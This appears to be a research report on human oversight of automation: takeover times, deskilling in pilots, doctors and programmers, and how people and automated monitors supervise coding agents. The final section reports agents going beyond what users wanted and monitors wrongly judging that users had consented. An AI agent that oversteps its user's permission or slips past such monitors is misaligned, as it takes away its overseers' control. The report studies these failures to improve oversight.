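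The S-70 is therefore poor evidence of how a lead pilot and a wingman hand over control. But its loss suggests that an air force needs a plan for a wingman that obeys neither its pilot nor its stored instructions. Suppose such a wingman is 30 miles from enemy territory and flying towards it at 500 miles per hour. The lead pilot has 3.6 minutes to regain contact with the wingman or shoot it down, and every minute she spends on the radio leaves less time to get into firing position. Commanders would have to decide beforehand who may order the wingman shot down and how close to enemy territory it may get.

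### Why taking over takes time

The Nogales pilot had been in charge of his aircraft for half an hour, yet he couldn't work out what was wrong with it in two minutes. A person who has only been monitoring a machine starts further behind, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When a pilot flies by hand, the aircraft's response to each movement keeps her up to date. Someone monitoring it has to look for that information and may have stopped looking. To take over, she has to rebuild her situation awareness by perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

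The best measurements of how long this takes come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in simulators. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or hazard and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the average across conditions as 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

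Much of that range depends on what drivers had to do. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers only had to brake at a red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds, perhaps because there was no hurry. Drivers generally took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration.

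Takeover times seem to vary more because of how long drivers need to understand the road than because of how long they need to move their hands. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers got ready to steer about equally fast in different situations, but how soon they first acted deliberately depended on the scene. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Their hands had to move the same distance in both, so they probably spent the extra second working out where the other cars were.

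A system that allows only the average response time will give many people too little time to take over. Liang and colleagues list a group of young drivers who were reading when asked to take over and who took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, roughly the following shares would have responded by each time.

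| Time since the request | Drivers who have acted |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15% |
| 3.6 seconds | 59% |
| 5 seconds | 82% |
| 7 seconds | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 99% |

These illustrative figures fit two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite. One considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered ten seconds adequate. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

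A person can also respond in time but respond badly. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis of the 129 studies covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who brakes after two seconds may have understood the danger or may have reacted to an alarm.

Fighter pilots train far more than drivers, so they may recover faster. But a driver can look up and see the road, while a lead pilot has to work out a distant aircraft's situation from a display while flying her own jet. At 600 miles per hour, a wingman covers about 1.7 miles in ten seconds. An air force would have to test its own pilots to know how much warning they need.

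### Asking before handing over

A machine can make a handover less surprising by asking first. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army study from November 2025 by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested whether this helps. Its 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours. At a desktop computer, they simultaneously handled the same four kinds of task as Ranes and colleagues' aviators: warning lights, radio calls, target tracking and fuel.

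Software estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software chose one task to automate, and when the estimate fell below a lower limit, it chose one to give back. The automation was deliberately mediocre, with a target score of 80% on most tasks, so handing everything over was not always wise.

The researchers varied two things and tested all four combinations (a 2 × 2 design). With voluntary handoffs (their word for handovers), a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it. A transparent display had an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's rules. An opaque display had only the switches. Each aviator did a ten-minute session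 with each combination.

To test situation awareness, the researchers froze the task, blanked the screen and asked questions. On questions about understanding, aviators scored 0.85 out of 1 with the opaque display and 0.82 with the transparent one when handoffs were voluntary, but only 0.70 and 0.57 when handoffs were forced.

Vogl and colleagues report the size of such effects as η² (eta squared), here in its "partial" form:

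η² = variation due to the condition / (variation due to the condition + unexplained variation)

η² ranges from 0 to 1, and is high when nearly everyone responds to the condition in the same direction and by a similar amount. With 24 people and two conditions, it equals F / (F + 23), where F is the usual test statistic. For the effect of handoff method on awareness, F was 31.75, so η² was 31.75 / 54.75, or 0.58. If the aviators' individual changes followed a bell curve, this would mean that about seven in eight of them did better with voluntary handoffs. It doesn't mean that awareness improved by 58%.

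The study's summary links the 0.58 to understanding, but that figure combines ten awareness measures. For understanding alone, η² was 0.63, which is a large effect. Part of it may be due to memory, because one of the sample questions asked which tasks the software had automated in the previous round, and an aviator who had flipped the switches herself would easily remember. On questions about what was currently on the screen, aviators did somewhat worse with voluntary handoffs.

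The effect on trust was smaller (η² = 0.34), and trust questionnaires showed no significant change. The clearest difference was in gaze. With forced handoffs, aviators spent 18% of their gaze on the automated fuel task with the opaque display and 33% with the transparent one. With voluntary handoffs, they spent 12% and 14%.

Vogl and colleagues interpret the reduced checking as better-calibrated trust. But the automation's reliability never changed, and they did not test whether aviators looked more when it was making mistakes. Looking less at software that scores about 80% could be well-judged trust or the start of complacency. The result is better evidence that people check a machine less when they chose to hand it the task than that their trust was better calibrated.

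A desktop task also leaves out much of what makes handovers dangerous. Nothing moved, nobody could be hurt, and the four tasks had little to do with one another. An aviator who took over the radio had to learn only one frequency, whereas someone taking over an aircraft in trouble has to learn where it is and what went wrong. In the voluntary condition, aviators were both asked to take over and free to refuse, so the experiment can't show whether a warning alone would have helped. The sizeable difference found among experienced aviators still makes a reasonable case for voluntary handoffs, but the size of the benefit in a cockpit is unknown.

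### Did transparency raise workload?

Vogl and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that transparent displays increased workload (η² = 0.35). They therefore recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations available on request. The idea is plausible because reading an extra panel takes attention from other tasks.

However, the average results don't support this claim. Aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. Their multitasking efficiency was higher with the transparent display (0.76 and 0.83) than with the opaque one (0.62 and 0.64), and they monitored the warning lights slightly better. The summary says that opaque displays helped aviators anticipate what would happen next, but the listed scores for this are much better with transparent displays (0.72 and 0.54) than with opaque ones (0.21 and 0.36). Only the scores for understanding were better with the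 opaque display.

Either the table has errors or the conclusion gets the direction of some effects wrong. The statistical method may have contributed to the conflict, because it merges many measures into combined scores, and a high combined score doesn't necessarily mean a high workload. The η² of 0.35 is good evidence that the displays made a difference, but not that transparency made the work harder. Until the researchers explain the conflict, designers shouldn't remove information from a cockpit because of this result.

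Most earlier research favours transparency. Vogl and colleagues recount that Thomas Sheridan and others argued in 1978 that operators need to see a machine's logic, and that later researchers expected this to improve awareness and help people trust machines appropriately. More recently, researchers have warned that extra information can overload a busy operator. Both can be true, depending on what the display shows. The confidence estimate in McGuirl and Sarter's icing study helped pilots because it showed them when to doubt the aid. The panel in the Army experiment gave the software's reasons for moving a task, but did not show an aviator whether the software was doing the task correctly.

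The Nogales pilot needed a clear message that the engine was off, so that he would know what to fix. A full account of the console's software would have slowed him down.

### Can a handover be voluntary when seconds count?

The Army aviators could ignore a suggestion with little consequence, but in an emergency the aircraft may be lost while the system waits for an answer. Auto GCAS takes the controls without waiting for approval because the pilot may be unconscious. In a sense she has already agreed to this, by leaving the system on and knowing roughly when it will act. An air force could get similar advance consent for a wingman to dodge a missile or avoid a collision, because people can define those emergencies precisely before the flight. It would be much harder to agree in advance on when the software may abandon a search or leave the lead pilot without cover.

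A designer could instead let the machine announce what it will do and act unless the human objects. How voluntary this handover is depends on the time allowed. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators of the most automated drones had 30 seconds to veto a shot, which is enough to look at the evidence if they aren't busy. If the window were two seconds, only about 15% of the drivers in the table who were reading would have done anything before it closed, and the handover would be forced on the rest.

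A forced handover to the human is usually more dangerous than one to the machine, because software that has been tracking the situation can take control in a fraction of a second, while a person needs longer. The reported results of the Army experiment combine forced handovers in both directions, so it is unclear which direction reduced understanding more.

Where possible, the software should keep flying the wingman until the pilot has accepted control, and do something safe in the meantime, such as turning away from the threat. Sometimes there will be nothing safe to do, for example if the wingman is already within range of several missile batteries. Even then, the software may do better than a pilot who has only just looked at the display.

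Accepting control should also take more than pressing a button, since a pilot can do that without understanding what the transfer will change. At Nogales, the pilot chose the handover himself, so asking for his consent would not have prevented the crash. A display that listed what the transfer would change, beginning with "fuel valve: closed", might have prevented it.

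## Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

A lead pilot has to know how to do a task herself to take it over from a wingman's software. If the software nearly always does it, she may be out of practice or may never have learned. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for expecting this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from flight decks.

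### Bainbridge's argument

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which are mostly routine. The operator keeps the rest, including the emergencies.
2. People get worse at skills they don't use. They lose fine control and timing, and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need.
3. Operators used to get their practice from the routine work that the machine now does.
4. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

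If all this is true, automation leaves people least prepared for the work where they are needed most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely take over.

However, designers sometimes have software handle the emergency and leave the routine flying to the pilot, as with Auto GCAS. Routine work also doesn't always exercise the skills an emergency needs. A pilot could hold a level course by hand for years without learning to recover from a stall. Research on pilots suggests that some unused skills fade much faster than others.

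### Airline pilots

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

Airline pilots keep flying, but they spend much of their time supervising automation. Following what the automation is doing might keep them in practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they at least sometimes turned off all the automation to keep their skills sharp.

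The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. On the way to the airport, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses, five of 48 altitudes and seven of 48 speeds. With the autopilot, they strayed from no courses, one altitude and four speeds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did worse at the thinking that flying requires. In some tests, the researchers took away the computer that tracks the route, so the pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons. In others, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify such faults.

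| Error | Pilots who made it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Did not tune the radio beacon correctly | 1 |
| Did not set the final approach course | 4 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Left the assigned altitude when an altimeter failed | 12 |
| Got a stall warning when the airspeed readings were false | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. When an instrument failed, almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare that instrument with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

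About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which suggests that following the automation closely maintains these skills. But distractible pilots might navigate badly however much they practise. The researchers also had no test results from before the pilots started using automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Still, all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly with beacons, so some loss is likely, at least in navigation.

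Other research has found more decline in hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and concluded that automation erodes fine control. *Stirring the Pot* reports that pilots' fine control was related to how much they had flown recently, especially on long-haul fleets. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within such limits.

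Pilots may not notice their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence on all five, although they believed they were still highly skilled. An air force therefore shouldn't rely on pilots to say when they need practice.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

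The French investigators found several causes of the Air France Flight 447 crash, though people often cite it as an example of lost skills. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists the pilots' wrong control inputs, their failure to recognise the stall and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Airbus and Air France also knew that the airspeed probes could ice up and had begun modifying them, though not yet on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory.

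The crash is a good example of automation suddenly handing a hard case to the crew. It is weaker evidence that unused skills fade, because the copilots could not have lost a skill that nobody had taught them. NASA slides on airline accidents list atrophied skills separately from general skills that pilots never really learned. Better probes might also have prevented the handover.

Some US rules already reflect that skills fade at different rates. As Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot can legally fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. The Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and it gave fuller guidance in 2022. If airlines respond only by having pilots steer more, those pilots will mostly practice the skill that the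 pilots in Casner's study had kept.

### What a lead pilot could lose

A lead pilot still flies her own fighter, so a wingman poses little threat to her flying skills, but her tactical skills are more at risk. If the wingman plans every search and decides when to use its radar, she gets less practice at planning searches and anticipating what the enemy will do. The pilots in Casner's study struggled with similar skills.

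The pilot also needs tactical knowledge to judge the wingman's behaviour. If she has planned many searches, she can see that the software has chosen a poor route. Without that experience, she must rely on the software's past record. She needs the same knowledge to take over the task, but has less time to apply it because she must first work out what the wingman is doing. She won't need to steer it by hand, since its autopilot does that.

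Pilots who train with loyal wingmen from the start might never develop these skills. New fighter pilots normally fly as wingmen before they qualify to lead, and learn tactics by carrying out an experienced pilot's plans. If uncrewed jets fill many of the wingman positions, new pilots will have fewer chances to learn this way. An air force could easily overlook the problem at first, because its first lead pilots will have learned tactics without the software. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants. The first people to monitor them were former manual operators, and later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

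It will take years to find out whether lead pilots lose skills this way, since CCAs are not yet in regular service and the Air Force plans to fly them little in peacetime. The simulator experiments by Lyons and Mator's team and by Scielzo and Lin examined how pilots worked with CCAs but did not test whether months of such work made them worse at the wingman's job. The military has faced a similar difficulty before. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points out that soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

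### Doctors who use AI

Medicine offers some evidence about experts who share a task with fallible software. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on.

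The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program, which let them see more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

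The study's figures support his doubts. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than before, so they had not lost much practice. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than without it in the first period. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for doctors searching less carefully, or perhaps a change in the patients or the workload lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out every other difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

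In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to work the AI doesn't do, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They considered this harmful only if clinics fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

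A larger Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma (in Poland) or a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (in Norway).

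| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change in Norway was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. The results for the experienced doctors make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, at least for polyps of this size. The Polish odds ratio for finding adenomas was 0.69, which is below the experienced doctors' 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 for finding these polyps after the AI was removed, compared with before.

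However, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. A lead pilot would be more like the Polish doctors, because her wingman's software would normally be working and she would only occasionally need to take over. The Norwegian result is therefore better evidence against permanent skill loss than against poor performance on the day the software fails.

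The Polish study remains unusual. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in no other study.

### People who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from forming a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

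Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap given in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is slightly smaller. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that is especially useful for checking a machine's work. This was probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

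Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four programmers who had it write the code finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been better at learning to begin with. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and nobody needed the library afterwards.

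*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger randomised experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In one, people practised 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three without help. The AI group solved 71% of the last three, and the other group solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations.

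An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap, 57% to 74%, but its method of excluding people who couldn't do basic fractions had removed more of them from the group without AI. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that AI made anyone worse at fractions than before, because the people without AI had just gotten more practice by solving problems themselves. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, which may have made it easier to give up.

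There is less evidence about longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of using AI improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had reached elite competitions. The elite programmers may have used AI to practise more effectively, but they could also have differed in talent or motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost it, but they may have asked for more help because they were already struggling.

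*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the wider question remains open. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of everyday AI use cover many people but don't show what they learned. The evidence from medical training has a similar gap. Five trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* showed that AI helped trainees find more adenomas, but didn't show how well the trainees would work without it after training.

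### Which skills to keep, and how

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. A lead pilot would probably benefit most from practising planning. She could plan a wingman's search before seeing the software's plan, then compare the two. This would take little effort on the ground and would also show her where the software's plans are poor.

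Van de Sande and colleagues recommend having doctors practice regularly with the AI off and measuring their performance with and without it separately. This measurement matters because practice may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, yet they found fewer adenomas than before. If the AI caused that fall, inattention was probably a bigger problem than lack of practice.

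Simulated failures help only if they are varied. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better when instruments failed. The researchers suspected that these pilots had practised only a few familiar failures. Instructors could instead introduce different faults without warning. Since no simulator can include an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training to teach general methods too. One method is to compare a suspicious reading with one from a second sensor that doesn't share the same weakness.

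Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest having long-haul pilots switch to short-haul flying more often so that they make more landings. An air force could similarly have new pilots fly some sorties as wingmen to an experienced human lead. This would use more crewed aircraft and flying hours, which loyal wingmen are partly meant to save. But it is probably the best way to teach skills that pilots would otherwise never learn, because practice sessions can only maintain skills they already have.

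Some skills aren't worth the practice needed to keep them. Suppose the software returns a task to the pilot once every 200 missions, and she does it correctly 90% of the time if she practises and 60% if she doesn't. Across 10,000 missions, practice would prevent 15 failures. The squadron should use the training time for something else if each failure wastes a few minutes of searching, but the practice is easily worth it if each could lead to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

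An air force also has to consider what else a skill is good for. Pilots whose aircraft had reliable backups could safely forget how to tune a radio beacon, but they would still need to know where they were. Similarly, a lead pilot may never need to enter a wingman's route point by point, but she does need to recognise a bad route. If she can't learn to do that without planning some routes herself, the squadron should keep teaching her to plan them.

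## Do people who oversee AI agents make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from programming, where people use agents every day and researchers can plant a fault and see who finds it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work, and that most controlled studies have used artificial checking tasks.

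### How people oversee agents in 2026

Some people approve individual actions, such as deleting a file or running a command, before the agent takes them. Others let the agent work and interrupt when they see something wrong, or review the finished work. Increasingly, people leave approvals to an automated monitor, a second AI model that checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

OpenAI released such a monitor for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. In August, Anthropic began making a similar monitor, called auto mode, the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system, and the monitor approved 713 of those and denied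 seven.

### Do people approve too much?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show overtrust, because nearly all the requests may be harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

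This result closely matches the 1993 experiment on complacency, in which people missed most of a steady machine's failures. The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on her own company's systems, so they may have been more careless. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the monitor the default. But even if working programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

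Other evidence suggests that people stop reading permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many users who reject a plan probably wanted something different, but they had to read the plan to know that. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner reported paying less attention as the requests became familiar, and another often approved them in a rush to finish something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. As in the laboratory, competing work seems to encourage complacency, so the aviation finding appears to hold for approvals.

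### Do experienced users stop watching?

Anthropic also studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported in its account of the study. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one instruction and the work the agent does in response.)

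Complacency alone would be expected to make experienced users interrupt less, but two other changes could raise their interruption rate. Users who stop approving each action can no longer block a bad one by refusing it, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. If their turns last twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute of work than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns.

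The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code required users to approve each action by default at the time, so some may have switched to automatic approval simply because they preferred it, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text that The Greek Courier reposted. The study shows that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but not whether they miss more errors, so complacency over months of use remains untested.

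In records of real work, users mostly correct an agent after it has finished a step. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure.

In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the final code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. The agent-written code had about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote, which makes the second explanation more plausible. But an automated scanner counted the flaws, and people may have given agents different kinds of work.

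### Why reviewers miss errors in finished work

Some finished work gets no formal review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes that agents had made to fairly significant software projects in May and June 2026. The projects had accepted 44.3% of them without a human reviewer on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, though somebody may have read the code elsewhere.

Reading an agent's work is often not enough to catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out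 of 5.

They had not simply accepted the code unchecked, as the number of cases that reached each step shows.

| Step | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code. In one task, the agent's code should have subtracted refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own work.

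This partly contradicts the 1993 research, in which people with no competing task caught nearly all the failures. Dissanayake's participants also had no competing task, but they missed 61% of the defects. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see a faulty reading, but a reviewer has to think of the right test to find a defect in code. More general checks would therefore have helped little.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people.

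Earlier research also found that people check a machine more thoroughly after seeing it fail. Dissanayake and colleagues found some support for this, but the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

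Participants also improved from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them the results of their first three tasks, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that telling reviewers what they missed can help for longer than a single visible failure does.

### Relying on automated monitors

If people miss so much, software could do the checking. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

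The monitor does less well on some real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of important systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating OpenAI's monitor as a guarantee.

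People could come to overtrust a monitor just as they overtrust an agent. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert programmers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI reviews helped them find more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved them no time. The reviews had redirected their attention, as one would expect from research on automation bias. But the result doesn't show that the AI made programmers miss more of the serious problems. No one has tested whether people supervise an agent less carefully when they know a monitor is running.

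Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four agent sessions at once under the monitor, but goes back to manual review for work that affects other teams. This seems a sensible compromise. His trust is specific in Lee and See's sense, because it depends on the task. Anthropic chose to publish his story, so he may not be typical.

### Distrust and disuse

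Permission requests seem to lead to disuse the same way false alarms do. If OpenAI's snapshot is typical, about 99% of requests concern actions that the monitor classifies as harmless. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users turn approvals off or write rules that allow far too much. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for some commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

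This confirms the aviation finding about disuse, but here people distrust the warnings. They may also trust the agent too much, which would make switching off the warnings more dangerous.

There is less evidence that people distrust the agents themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action showed a little needless distrust, refusing about 6% of the necessary ones.

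The frequent objections in Baumann's records are weaker evidence of distrust. Many were probably justified, because users ended up discarding or replacing about 40% of the agents' code. To identify needless checking, researchers would have to compare the time checking takes with the errors it catches. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that watching an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

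Usage records can't show how many people have given up on agents, because those people no longer appear in them. The records may also omit failed sessions by people who do appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and never recorded, counting them would lower the average success score from 73 out of 100 to 59. Whether distrust leads people to abandon useful agents is therefore untested.

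### Taking over an agent's task

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the out-of-the-loop problem with AI agents. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students then had to add features to their own page without the agent.

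Students who used the agent built more accurate pages at first and finished sooner. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, and they were not much better at adding the new features, despite starting from better pages. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the first page's accuracy, the agent's users did worse at adding features. This adjusted result is less reliable than the direct comparison because the agent affected the first page's accuracy.

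How students accepted the agent's edits may also have mattered. Seven who approved them file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let edits through by sending the next instruction. The first group also knew more about web programming at the start. Even so, they understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot.

The experiment is evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem, since supervising the agent left students with a poorer understanding of the work they took over. But they took over a finished page and had 20 minutes to change it, and did not have to rescue a task that was going wrong.

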